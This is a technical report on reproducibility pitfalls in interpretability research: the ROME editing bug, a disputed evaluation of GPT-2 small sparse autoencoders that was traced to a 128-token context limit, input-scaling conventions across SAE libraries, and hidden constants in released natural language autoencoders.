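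To find them, Gupta and colleagues made single edits to GPT-2 XL and to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They recorded the size of each update and the variety of words in ten texts that the edited model generated. Edits from zsRE, a question-answering benchmark, all produced small updates and coherent texts. Edits from CounterFact, a set of false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled for testing edits, fell into two clusters, one with far larger updates.

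Gupta and colleagues wrote two consistent versions. r-ROME uses the averaged key everywhere, as in the paper's equation, and p-ROME uses the bare key everywhere. Both reduced the largest updates by orders of magnitude. The table gives their scores for GPT-J on the same 5,000 CounterFact records, first with each edit made to a fresh copy of the model and then with all edits made to one copy in sequence. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded prompts. The neighbour score is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer still has the higher probability, as it should. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three. Fluency falls when generated text becomes repetitive.

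| | Original code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate edits: efficacy | 99.92 | 99.74 | 99.90 |
| Separate edits: paraphrase | 96.29 | 99.09 | 97.04 |
| Separate edits: neighbours | 75.80 | 80.62 | 80.00 |
| Separate edits: overall | 89.32 | 92.22 | 91.42 |
| Separate edits: fluency | 621.96 | 621.67 | 621.17 |
| In sequence: efficacy | 62.43 | 97.92 | 99.94 |
| In sequence: paraphrase | 59.12 | 96.23 | 94.05 |
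| In sequence: neighbours | 52.05 | 59.52 | 52.57 |
| In sequence: overall | 57.53 | 80.20 | 75.64 |
| In sequence: fluency | 569.78 | 591.10 | 504.18 |

The original code scores only three points below r-ROME overall on separate edits, but more than 22 points below it when the edits are made in sequence. Its three percentages for sequential edits are not far above the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two answers. Its results on four standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment, also collapsed almost immediately.

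The consistent versions also damage the model. r-ROME's neighbour score falls from 80.62 to 59.52 over the sequence of edits, and Gupta and colleagues accept this slower decline as a limitation of ROME itself. p-ROME has the highest efficacy in sequential editing but the lowest fluency, below even that of the original code.

The version that follows the equation scores slightly better on single edits than the faulty one, so the correction doesn't undermine the original paper's main claim that middle-layer MLPs store facts in an editable form. However, sudden collapse after one edit was evidence of a problem with the code rather than the method.

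### Why particular subjects cause collapse

Yang and colleagues started with edits they already knew would ruin a model. In earlier work, they had collected these edits from CounterFact separately for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. They compared them with 1,000 random edits from the rest of CounterFact, splitting each update into its numerator, a matrix, and its denominator.

| Average per edit | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 |
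|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator, normal edits | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Denominator, collapse cases | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Norm of numerator, normal edits | 79.91 | 88.69 | 16.52 |
| Norm of numerator, collapse cases | 168.55 | 140.27 | 4.57 |

The numerators differ by at most a factor of four, but the denominators of the collapse cases are more than two hundred times smaller than those of normal edits. For GPT-2 XL, dividing the average numerator by the average denominator gives about 8 for normal edits and about 4,000 for collapse cases. These are ratios of averages, and one of them uses a heavily rounded 0.04, so they only indicate the order of magnitude.

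Next they put the averaged key in every position, so their version, C-ROME, has the same formula as r-ROME. They measured the harm by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text worse. A perplexity of 70 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 70 equally likely tokens. The table gives the highest perplexity after any single edit in each group.

| Highest perplexity | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 |
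|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 68.77 | 49.04 | 33.18 |
| Original code, collapse cases | 26,084.66 | 25,909.24 | 10,574.76 |
| Original code, normal edits | 74.32 | 50.77 | 36.68 |
| C-ROME, collapse cases | 70.71 | 51.77 | 33.20 |
| C-ROME, normal edits | 70.28 | 50.57 | 33.55 |

In GPT-2 XL, changing the key reduces the worst collapse case from 26,084.66 to 70.71, with the model, the facts and the rest of the procedure kept the same. This is strong evidence that the key caused the collapse, but it doesn't explain why the original code did so little harm to all the other facts.

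In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all collapse cases have a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. ROME takes the key at the subject's last token, which in these cases is also the prompt's first token, where both models have very different activations from those at later tokens. The averaged key isn't affected, because each random opening moves the subject further along. The two keys then point in unrelated directions, as in the last row of the two-dimensional example. Subjects often come first, but if they have more than one token, ROME takes the key from a later position. This is true of LeBron James in "{} plays the sport of", the sample request in ROME's instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

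Yang and colleagues tested this explanation and found that the first tokens of normal prompts have the same unusual keys, although edits to those prompts cause no collapse. When they put random text in front of the collapse prompts, the bare keys looked like those of any other subject. Llama 2 doesn't collapse on the facts that make the other two models collapse, because its tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. Without that marker, Llama 2, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b all collapsed on these facts.

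Part of the effect comes from the token's position embedding, the vector that encodes its place in the text. Yang and colleagues took harmless edits whose subject was the second token and gave that token the first token's position embedding. GPT-2 XL's average perplexity after the edit rose from 68.81 to 39,714.90, while GPT-J's did not change. They suggest that the rest of the effect arises because the first token can't take in information from any other token. Consistent with this, they found no such difference in the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to every other.

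The same explanation would account for the clean results on zsRE, which Gupta and colleagues found surprising and did not explain. They listed zsRE's question format as one of several differences from CounterFact. A question usually begins with a word such as "what" or "which", so its subject is rarely the first token.

Llama 2 has its own 21 collapse cases among CounterFact's 21,919 records. These follow a different pattern, which Yang and colleagues could not explain, but using consistent keys prevents these collapses too.

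### The consistent version protects the model but often loses the edit

C-ROME keeps perplexity normal on the collapse cases, but in most of them the model doesn't learn the new fact. The edit succeeded in 5.19% of these cases for GPT-2 XL, 30.59% for GPT-J and 18.65% for Llama 2, whereas the rate for normal cases is typically above 90%.

The algebra predicts this failure. C-ROME makes the matrix return v* for the averaged key. For the bare key, which the test prompt produces, it returns

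Ŵk₀ = Wk₀ + (v* − Wk̄) · (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k₀)/(k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄)

The small number that used to be the denominator is now in the numerator. With the values from the two-dimensional example, the fraction is 0.03/9, so the bare prompt receives about 0.3% of the intended change. The original code gave the bare prompt the full change and broke the model, whereas C-ROME barely changes the model or the old answer.

As a further repair, Yang and colleagues put random text before the prompt at test time whenever the subject comes first, so that the test key resembles the averaged one. This raised the success rate on collapse cases to 100% for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On reworded prompts, the success rate for these cases was only 16.88% and 32.94%, compared with 41.88% and 50.00% for normal cases. The extra text didn't help Llama 2, which had a success rate of 12.70%.

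This repair is awkward because whoever uses the edited model has to add the text. Without it, the model doesn't use the new fact when a sentence opens with the subject, even though the fact is in the weights. p-ROME should have the reverse problem. Its edit is exact for the bare key, but if the two keys are nearly at right angles, the edit has little effect when the subject is in the middle of a text. It may also affect other words. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, first-token keys lie on average only 0.578 from their common centre, against 13.895 for later tokens, so an edit to one first-token subject should affect texts that begin with something else. The scores for p-ROME are averages over all subjects, so either effect would hardly change them.

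### How good averages hid the fault

Meng and colleagues tested ROME one edit at a time and averaged the results. On 7,500 CounterFact records, GPT-2 XL got an overall score of 89.2, against 66.9 for the best competing method. Fluency was 621.9, compared with 626.6 for the unedited model. Some of the edits destroy the model, but readers can't tell that from either figure.

The problem went unnoticed mostly because collapses are rare. The success rates that Yang and colleagues report for GPT-2 XL are consistent with 77 collapse cases, a count that also appears in their appendix. That is 0.35% of CounterFact, so even if all 77 scored zero, each average percentage would fall by about a third of a point. Efficacy might not fall at all, because the code's update is exact for the bare prompt. Rerunning the released code wouldn't have raised much suspicion either. Gupta and colleagues got 89.32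 for GPT-J with the original code, and the published figure, from a different sample of 2,000 records, was 91.5. A worst case or a histogram of update sizes would have shown the problem at once, and the code prints the number it divides by at every edit.

In sequential editing each edit carries over to the next, so one bad edit spoils every later result. If 0.35% of edits are bad, the chance of having made at least one is about 50% after 200 edits and 97% after 1,000. Gupta and colleagues attribute the late discovery largely to the lack of sequential editing tests, and to earlier work not checking edited models on other tasks. Meng and colleagues had little reason to test sequential editing, because they presented ROME as a tool for understanding how models store facts, one fact at a time, and said that it wasn't meant for large-scale use.

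The repair for the test prompts is also hard to judge from an average, because the cases it targets are rare. r-ROME's efficacy on separate edits is 0.18 points below the original's, a difference of nine edits in 5,000. If collapse cases are as common for GPT-J as for GPT-2 XL, 5,000 edits would include about 18 of them. r-ROME could therefore average 99.74% while failing on half of the subjects it was meant to fix.

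### The fix in editing libraries

Many people run ROME from a library of editing methods rather than from the original code. The documentation for one such library, EasyEdit's *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, listed ROME and r-ROME as separate methods by May 2024. Someone had asked for the corrected version on the project's issue tracker, and the maintainers agreed to add it and invited Gupta to contribute the code. r-ROME was in use by June, when a user reported an error with number formats in it.

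The library is still active, and Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* dates the library's latest recorded change to February 2026. The corrected update is available under its own name, but a user who selects "ROME" may still get the mixed keys. In November 2024 EasyEdit announced that it had fixed computational bugs related to ROME and MEMIT and updated a table of published results accordingly. EasyEdit didn't name the bugs in the announcement, so anyone who selects plain ROME there would need to check which key the code puts in the denominator.

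## Sparse autoencoders: two teams measure the same weights and disagree

The ROME failures came from code that departed from the paper's equation. Two researchers can also get conflicting results when both run working code on the same weights, because they may choose different text or give the model different amounts of it at once. This happened in February 2024 with a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and the researchers worked out the cause in public.

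### The released SAEs and the conflicting figures

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released twelve SAEs on 2 February, one for the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small. Each has about 25,000 learned directions, or features. Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

One way to test an SAE is to run the model on some text, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and measure how well the model still predicts the next token. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the text. GPT-2 small normally has a loss of about 3.3, which corresponds to a typical p of 3.7%. Bloom reported that the loss stayed below 3.6 whichever of the twelve SAEs he used.

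Sam Marks, who had trained his own SAEs on the Pythia models, loaded Bloom's weights for layers 1 and 7 into his evaluation code. He posted his figures in the comments under Bloom's post, then repeated the test on text from OpenWebText.

| | Bloom | Marks, first run | Marks, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: variance explained | 98.37% | 92% | 95% |
| Layer 1: active features per token | 14.68 | 17.5 | 15 |
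| Layer 1: features ever active | 83.4% | 54% | 46% |
| Layer 1: loss with reconstruction | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| Layer 7: variance explained | 93.08% | 82% | 86% |
| Layer 7: active features per token | 57.29 | 65.4 | 59.2 |
| Layer 7: features ever active | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| Layer 7: loss with reconstruction | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

A loss of 6.45 corresponds to a typical p of 0.16%, less than a twentieth of the normal value. The layer 1 SAE did the model almost no harm according to Bloom's figures, but nearly destroyed its ability to predict text according to Marks's. Marks thought the bug was as likely to be in his own code as in Bloom's.

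Marks and Bloom found different shares of features that were ever active because Marks had looked at only 8,192 tokens. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 has a 56% chance of appearing in a sample of that size. Marks accepted Bloom's count as correct.

### Wrong activations, padding and the dataset

Bloom first suspected his own loss figure, because it might have come from one small batch at the end of training. He recalculated it over more batches and still found a low loss. He also had the model generate text with an SAE spliced in, and the text was about as good as usual. He put the chance of a simple bug at 80% and ranked three possible causes: Marks was using the wrong activations, his text contained a lot of padding, or his dataset was different.

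Marks probably gave the SAE the right activations. He had already compared the activations from his software, nnsight, with those from TransformerLens, the library that Bloom used, and they were the same. His counts of active features were also close to Bloom's, which would be unlikely if he had given the SAE the wrong input. The mistake would have been easy to make, though. Bloom's "layer 1" is the stream before block 1, which is the stream after the model's first block because the count starts at 0. Someone who took the stream after block 1 instead would get a vector of the same width from one block too late.

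Padding is the filler tokens added to short texts to bring them up to a common length. In his first comment, Marks had raised it as a possible fault in Bloom's code, since filler is easy to predict and would lower the average loss. Bloom replied that he used hardly any. This suspicion lasted longer than the others because a third researcher, Logan Riggs, had tried the same test and got figures closer to Bloom's. Marks believed that Riggs's handling of padding and tokenisation was more like Bloom's.

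Marks tested the effect of the dataset by switching to OpenWebText. Variance explained rose by three or four points, and the number of active features moved closer to Bloom's. But the loss worsened from 5.95 to 6.45 at layer 1, so a different dataset could explain part of the gap in reconstruction quality but not the gap in loss.

### The variance formula and the decoder bias

Marks found an error in how Bloom's code computed variance explained. The code divided the reconstruction error by the average squared length of the activations without first subtracting their mean. The average squared length equals the variance plus the squared length of the mean, so the denominator was too large and the score too high. For this alone to turn 95% into 98.37%, the squared length of the mean would have to be about twice the variance. Bloom agreed and corrected the formula, but his scores barely changed.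 The error also couldn't have explained the loss, which doesn't depend on this formula.

Marks then proposed two tests that could locate a fault without anyone first guessing its cause. In the first, Bloom would run his splicing code with the original activations in place of the reconstructions, which should give exactly the normal loss. In the second, Bloom would use his own code to evaluate Marks's SAEs. If he got a much better loss than Marks had, the two programs computed the loss differently. If he got a much worse one, there had probably been an error in transferring the weights between codebases.

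Bloom tried one of Marks's SAEs and got very bad results, which led him to the decoder bias. This is a vector b that an SAE adds to its output, usually close to the average activation. In many SAEs the code also subtracts b from the input:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + e)
x̂ = Df + b

Here x is the activation, f holds the feature strengths, W and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, e is the encoder bias, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. An SAE that doesn't subtract b from x can compute the same function if its encoder bias is e − Wb. But if code subtracts b from the input of an SAE trained without that step, it wrongly subtracts Wb from the feature values before the ReLU. If this takes 3 from a feature whose value should be 2, the result is −1, which the ReLU sets to zero.

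Bloom concluded that Marks's SAEs didn't subtract b from the activations. When he added b to the activations beforehand to cancel the subtraction, the results became reasonable, and he hoped that this was the only problem. Marks replied that his code did subtract b. He had also checked that Bloom's SAEs gave the same outputs for the same inputs in both codebases, and shifting his inputs by b in either direction made his results worse. Bloom then tried adding b for all of Marks's residual stream SAEs, which helped with some but not others. He withdrew the explanation and said he had been too hasty.

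Bloom's mistake is instructive because an experiment seemed to support him. He predicted that a specific change would repair a specific failure, and for one SAE it did. Only testing the change on the other SAEs showed that the repair was a coincidence or had fixed a different problem.

### The 128-token limit

Riggs found that the actual cause was context length. Bloom had trained and evaluated his SAEs on contexts of 128 tokens, while Marks had evaluated them on contexts of any length up to GPT-2 small's limit of 1,024 tokens. The SAEs' performance dropped sharply beyond position 128. When Marks restricted his test to 128 tokens, he could replicate Bloom's results.

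Both losses were therefore correct for the text that produced them. An average over positions doesn't show that the loss jumps partway through a text. If a text has 1,024 tokens and the loss averages 3.33 over the first 128, an overall loss of 6.45 means that the other 896 average 6.9. Riggs plotted the loss against position, which makes the jump obvious.

The context length, 128 tokens, was hard to find. Bloom's post lists the number of features, the sparsity penalty, the learning rate, the amount of data and how he shuffled activations, but not the context length. The Hugging Face page for the released weights, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, repeats these settings almost word for word. Bloom credits the shuffling method to Neel Nanda, whose *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) describes filling a buffer from prompts of 128 tokens each. A careful reader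 could have traced the number from there, but would have had little reason to look.

Bloom's checks also couldn't reveal the problem, because more batches of 128 tokens give the same low loss. If his generated samples were short, they may have looked normal for the same reason, but he doesn't report their length.

On 27 February, Anders (2024) followed up with a systematic test in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. He ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through GPT-2 small in contexts of 1,024 tokens and measured the performance of Bloom's SAEs at each position. The reconstruction error, the number of active features, the sum of their strengths and the model's loss all stayed reasonable up to position 128 and then rose steeply. Performance deteriorated much more in layers 1 to 4 than in later layers. In the discussion under the post,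 Anders added that the last layers still worked fairly well up to about 200 tokens.

Activation norms don't explain the failure, since they were slightly smaller late in a context than early on, and Anders saw no dominant relationship between norm and error. The exception was the special token that opens each text, whose activation is so much larger than the others that he had to leave it out of the averages.

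If the number of active features rises steeply after position 128, Marks's counts in the original exchange should have been well above Bloom's, but they were nearly the same. It would explain this if Marks's code measured sparsity on short stretches of text and loss on whole texts. Neither he nor Bloom discussed the discrepancy.

Anders's own post also had a small silent failure. One plot appeared to show the model predicting text better with the reconstructions than with its real activations. A reader asked about this, and Anders traced it to a bug in the plotting script. The bug was easy to notice only because the result was implausible.

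### Why the Pythia SAE kept working

Marks made the same plot for one of his own SAEs, trained on layer 1 of Pythia-70M. It showed no break at 128 tokens, even though he had also trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens. He offered two guesses about why.

His first guess is about how the models represent position. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's embedding, so position vectors are in the residual stream from the start. An SAE trained on 128-token contexts gets no training on the vectors for later positions. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which rotate certain vectors inside the attention blocks by an angle that depends on position. This adds no position vector to the residual stream, so activations at position 500 can look much like those at position 100.

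His second guess is that the training data may have made a difference, because Marks had trained on texts of varying length and padded the shorter ones at the start. Another commenter thought the cause was probably learned position vectors combined with short training contexts, and that changing either would prevent the failure. Bloom replied that this made sense and that he would start some training runs with longer contexts.

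Nobody in the exchange reported testing these explanations, and comparing the two SAEs can't distinguish between them, because both the model and the training data differ. In the discussion of Anders's results, one participant agreed that the position vectors probably account for most of the error at layer 0, where the activation is the token embedding plus the position vector. But activations at all later layers are about ten times larger, so the position vector is only a small part of what those SAEs receive, which is an argument against the first explanation. A direct test would be to give the layer 0 SAE the token embedding alone and add the position vector back afterwards. Another would be to train two SAEs on GPT-2 that differ only in context length.

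Marks was unsure which loss people should report. The SAEs do well on the task Bloom trained them for, and a published score should reflect that. But someone who downloads them and runs ordinary documents through GPT-2 small will soon exceed the lengths at which they work. He suggested reporting the loss at both the training length and arbitrary length.

Even the undisputed losses are hard to interpret without a reference point. One commenter estimated that an increase in loss of 0.3, close to that of Bloom's worst layer, is roughly the difference between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. Another replied that the datasets and tokenizers differ too much for a direct comparison. Bloom, who had called his scores "pretty good", suggested changing this to say that they were good compared with his previous results.

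### The same error on four scales

Marks and Bloom also disagreed about reconstruction error, but here the cause was mostly harmless. Bloom's code rescaled the squared error before reporting it, and Marks's did not. Both programs also averaged the error over the coordinates of the activation, although Marks argued that one should sum over coordinates and average only over tokens. By his definition, both sets of figures were too low, by a factor of 768 for GPT-2 small and 512 for his Pythia model.

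We can estimate the size of the effect from Marks's second run at layer 1, which gave an error of 0.069 and 95% of variance explained. These two numbers imply a variance of about 1.4 per coordinate.

| How the code reports the error | Value |
|---|---|
| Squared error, averaged over coordinates | 0.069 |
| Squared error, summed over coordinates | 53 |
| Squared error divided by the variance | 0.05 |
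| Averaged squared error divided by the length of the centred activation | about 0.002 |

All four values describe the same reconstructions. Marks concluded that it might be better to report only the variance explained.

The choice of scale also changes how strongly the sparsity penalty acts in training, as the algebra earlier in the report showed. Three people read Bloom's loss differently. Georg Lang, whom Bloom cites in the post, treated it as plain squared error, which would weaken the penalty's effect in later layers. Marks read the code as dividing the squared error by the variance, which would strengthen the effect in those layers. Another commenter quoted the line and asked why it contained a square root. With the root, the code divides by the length of the centred activation, and the penalty acts equally strongly at every layer.

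If the quoted line is the one Bloom trained with, neither Lang's explanation nor Marks's objection applies. The number of active features does rise with depth, from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, as Lang's account predicts, but it would also rise if later layers represented more things at once.

### How published SAEs scale their input

Marks could feed raw activations into Bloom's SAEs because Bloom had rescaled only the loss. Other developers rescale the activations themselves, and anyone who uses their SAEs has to do the same or know that the weights already account for the rescaling.

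Anthropic's recipe multiplies all activations by one constant to make their average norm √d, where d is the model's width. Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, follows the same rule, and its developers publish the average norm with each SAE's settings. OpenAI's recipe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* centres each activation separately and scales it to norm 1. Gemma Scope's developers used one constant during training, chosen to make the mean squared norm 1. After training, they adjusted the weights so that users can pass in raw activations.

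| SAEs | Scaling in training | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, GPT-2 small | None | Pass in raw activations |
| Anthropic's recipe | One constant, average norm √d | Multiply the input by s and divide the output by s |
| Llama Scope | One constant, average norm √d | The same, with s calculated from the published average norm |
| OpenAI's recipe | Mean and norm of each activation | Save both numbers for each activation and restore them afterwards |
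| Gemma Scope | One constant, later absorbed into the weights | Pass in raw activations |

Omitting s does damage because of the encoder bias. Suppose a feature activates when the input's dot product with its encoder direction exceeds 2. If s is 4, a raw dot product of 1 should be scaled to 4 and activate the feature, but without scaling it stays below 2 and the feature is inactive. If s is 0.25, a raw dot product of 5 should be scaled to 1.25 and leave the feature inactive, but without scaling the feature activates. The SAE therefore activates too few features in the first case and too many in the second, and in both it still returns a vector of the right width.

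Users can build a single scaling constant s into the weights in two ways, so that they don't have to apply it separately. The first is to multiply W by s and divide D and b by s. The second is to leave W and D unchanged and divide both biases, along with any activation thresholds, by s. The reconstructions are identical, but the feature strengths in the second version are smaller by a factor of s. A rule such as "count the feature as present above strength 5" would therefore give different answers for two versions of the same SAE.

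OpenAI's scaling can't be built into the weights, because every activation has its own mean and norm. If the user forgets to restore the mean and norm before splicing, the model receives a vector of norm about 1 in place of a much longer one. The next blocks then overwrite most of its direction, as with the small injection scale in the NLA example.

The choice of scaling also affects which tokens count most in training. With a single scaling constant, an activation with a very large norm, such as the one at the first token, dominates the squared error, whereas OpenAI's scaling gives every activation equal weight.

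Context length also varies between recipes. OpenAI's researchers trained on contexts of 64 tokens, half the length that caused the trouble with Bloom's SAEs, though they stated this in the paper.

### What current libraries store and what they removed

Bloom's training code grew into SAELens, now a widely used library for training and loading SAEs. Its developers have had to decide which conventions to save with the weights. When they restructured the code, they wrote in the changelog that SAEs "need to store at least enough information to run them" (the software security service Safety CLI keeps a copy). They also moved the choice of input normalisation into the basic settings of every SAE. Later, they added the estimated scaling constant to the checkpoints saved during training. The constant is an average over data, so someone with only the weights and the name of the normalisation method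 would have to estimate it again.

SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* explains that each SAE uploaded with the library has a cfg.json file containing its training settings. These include the context size, the point in the model from which the activations come, the input normalisation and whether the code subtracts the decoder bias from the input. It warns that Anthropic's settings assume normalised activations. It also suggests switching off a TransformerLens option that centres the weights writing to the residual stream. Such preprocessing can change activations without changing the model's predictions.

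The saved settings can describe a different kind of SAE from the one the researcher trained. BatchTopK, a type the developers recommend, keeps a fixed average number of features per token across a batch. This rule doesn't work for a single input, so the library saves a BatchTopK SAE as a JumpReLU SAE, in which a feature is active if it exceeds a fixed threshold. The input scale matters more after this conversion. If all inputs in a batch are ten times too long and the biases are small, BatchTopK picks roughly the same features because the largest are still the largest, but a fixed threshold lets many more through.

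According to the SAELens migration guide, version 6 of the library removed several options, including normalisation of the squared error, separate normalisation of decoder directions, the choice of starting value for the decoder bias, and ghost gradients, a technique for reviving features that have stopped being active. The developers say that so many options confused new users and that best practice had changed. Their example settings still include input normalisation and the decoder bias subtraction.

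The change to decoder normalisation stops an SAE from lowering its sparsity penalty by lengthening its decoder directions. If a direction doubles in length, the SAE can halve that feature's strength and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty. Older programs were meant to prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1. Nanda reports that his code removed the part of each update that pointed along the direction but never reset the length, so the lengths drifted and may have affected his other results. SAELens now multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction before applying the penalty, so lengthening the direction no longer reduces the penalty.

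The removals also mean that nobody can retrain Bloom's SAEs to his description with the current version alone. Of the three techniques he named as the most useful, only the gradual increase of the learning rate at the start is still available. Ghost gradients are gone, and the decoder bias now always starts at zero instead of at the geometric median of the activations, a kind of average that outliers affect less. The current version also lacks the rescaling of the squared error.

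One of the missing techniques, ghost gradients, had never worked as intended in Bloom's code. The technique should pass the encoder's output z for a dead feature through an exponential, which gives a usable gradient even when z is negative. Bloom's code applied a ReLU first, so every negative z gave exp(0) = 1. The gradient was therefore zero, and the encoder got no signal to revive the feature. A reader noticed the error within a day of the post. Bloom's SAEs still had few dead features, because he had also cut the number of features from about 50,000 to 25,000, and smaller SAEs have fewer dead ones. He later wrote that this change had hidden the bug.

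Sparsity coefficients are especially risky to copy between versions. Bloom used 0.00008, Nanda used 0.003, and the SAELens example for a standard SAE uses 5. These values are for different models and different parts of the network, so they could differ even under one convention. But the loss function also changed between versions, so a user who puts Bloom's value into the current version would probably get an SAE with far too many active features.

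The context length of Bloom's SAEs is now easy to find. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, the catalogue page for the layer 0 SAE, lists a context size of 128 next to the dataset and the point in the model where the SAE belongs. Users still have to apply this limit themselves, because the SAE processes each activation separately, without the token's position, and will process an activation from position 500 like any other.

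## Natural language autoencoders: the paper, the released code and the rebuilds

An SAE takes in an activation and returns one, so its users mainly have to match the scale of the input and the context length. An NLA puts two language models between the activation and its reconstruction, so its users also have to match two prompts, a placeholder token and an injection scale. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, with training code and trained model pairs for several open models. Other people have since built their own versions, with injection scales from about 1 to 150.

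### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first run the target model, the one they want to interpret, on text snippets cut off at random points. They record the residual stream at the last token of each snippet, in a middle or later layer. For the three Claude models in their main evaluations, the layer was two thirds of the way through the model. About 95% of the text resembles pretraining data, and the rest comes from post-training transcripts of earlier Claude models.

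The verbalizer and the reconstructor start as copies of the target model and can't yet do their jobs. The researchers therefore give Claude Opus 4.5 each snippet, without the activation, and ask what a language model would be thinking about at the point where the text ends. They then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. They call this supervised stage the warm start.

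The verbalizer's prompt is a request to describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector should go. The program replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, scaled to norm α, and the verbalizer generates an explanation token by token. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activations came from. Its input is the explanation inside a second fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

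The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no summaries. The verbalizer receives a higher reward when its explanation leads to a smaller reconstruction error, and a penalty for drifting from its starting style. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, but no gradient passes from it into the verbalizer, which receives only a score. For Gemma-3-27B, this stage took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

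Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Chalnev independently arrived at a very similar design, with a warm start, a verbalizer, a reconstructor and the same kind of penalty. The general design is evidently not hard to find, though the constants are harder to work out.

### The injection scale in the main text and the appendix

Someone who read only the main text, with its unit-norm activations and unspecified "fixed constant factor", might well try a scale of 1.

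The appendix corrects that impression. It describes α as large and hardcoded in the open models, and gives two ways to choose the value. The first is to try several scales and fine-tune two verbalizers at each, one on the correct summaries and one on randomised summaries. The verbalizer trained on randomised summaries can learn their style but can't get any help from the activation. The difference between the two final losses therefore indicates how much information the other verbalizer gets from the injected vector, and the best α is the one with the largest difference.

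The formula printed for this procedure seems to have its sign reversed. The text describes the gap between the loss on randomised labels and the loss on correct ones, but the formula to maximise is L(AV_train) − L(AV_rand), where AV is the verbalizer. If L is the loss and "train" refers to the correct labels, this is the gap with a minus sign. With invented losses, the difference looks like this:

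| α | Loss, randomised | Loss, correct | Gap as described | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 150 | 2.10 | 1.60 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The description gives a scale of 150, but the formula as printed gives 1. Most people would work out the intended meaning, but a program that implemented the printed formula would run without errors and return the worst scale in the sweep.

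The second method, a rule of thumb from these sweeps, sets α near the 75th percentile of activation norms at the chosen layer, measured over a large corpus. The norms have to come from raw activations, because normalising the activations first, as the main text suggests, makes every norm, and therefore the percentile, equal to 1.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbalizer as "meaningfully sensitive" to α and say they didn't tune α again during reinforcement learning. They call the sweep an imperfect proxy, because a larger injection can also shift the loss at the first step. In informal tests, replacing the constant with a learned affine map worked slightly better, and they weakly recommend it for future versions. They also say that the logarithm in the reward no longer serves its original purpose. These disclosures help anyone rebuilding the method, who would otherwise have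 to treat every detail as deliberate. But the discussion of α gives a procedure instead of a value for each model, so a rebuild that follows the procedure may use a different value from the original.

### Settings in the code and the metadata

The official releases come from an account called kitft, whose *NLA Models* lists pairs for models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. On the page for the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, kitft states that the activations are the output of block 20 but gives no injection scale. For the full procedure, kitft refers users to separate instructions.

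The scale is in nla_meta.yaml, which accompanies each checkpoint. According to ToolHunter's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an entry in a directory of software tools, this file contains the prompt template, the injection token IDs and the scale factors, and the documentation says to load it instead of hard-coding constants. This account is second-hand, but several rebuilds have kept the same file and give the same advice.

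| Choice | Main text | Appendix | Code or metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection scale | A fixed constant factor | Large; how to choose it | The number |
| Placeholder | A special token | Its position in the prompt | Its ID and the IDs of its neighbours |
| Layer | Middle to late | | Exact index |
| Claude's summaries | Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 4–5 features, up to 150–200 words | 2–3 features, about 80 words |
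| Reconstructor's last step | Affine map | Value head at the last token | Probably a matrix without a constant vector |

The file records the tokens on either side of the placeholder as a safeguard. In AlexWortega's rebuild, the placeholder is an unusual Korean character with ID 149705, and it must stand between tokens 29 and 522. The injection function, copied from the official code, checks these neighbours and stops the program if the tokenizer has split the prompt differently, instead of putting the activation in the wrong place. For Qwen3.6-27B, a different placeholder has ID 158983 and its right-hand neighbour is 510, so IDs copied from one model may be wrong for another.

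The fourth row of the table shows a real difference between the printed method and the released one. The prompt in the appendix asks Claude for four or five features, but AlexWortega, who used the template from the released code, describes one that asks for two or three. The output of the released models fits the shorter version. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, write that the official pairs produce three-paragraph explanations, with the last paragraph about the token itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also mention a length of about 500 tokens per explanation, while the released configuration for Qwen2.5-7B allows 150, as does *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, a rebuild for Gemma 4. A longer explanation can carry more information, so someone who followed the printed prompt and limit could get an FVE different from the released pair's without making a mistake.

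The last row is less certain. The paper calls the reconstructor's final layer affine, but AlexWortega, which reused the official model code unchanged, lists it as a matrix with no constant vector. This probably does little harm, since the earlier layers can learn to produce a constant.

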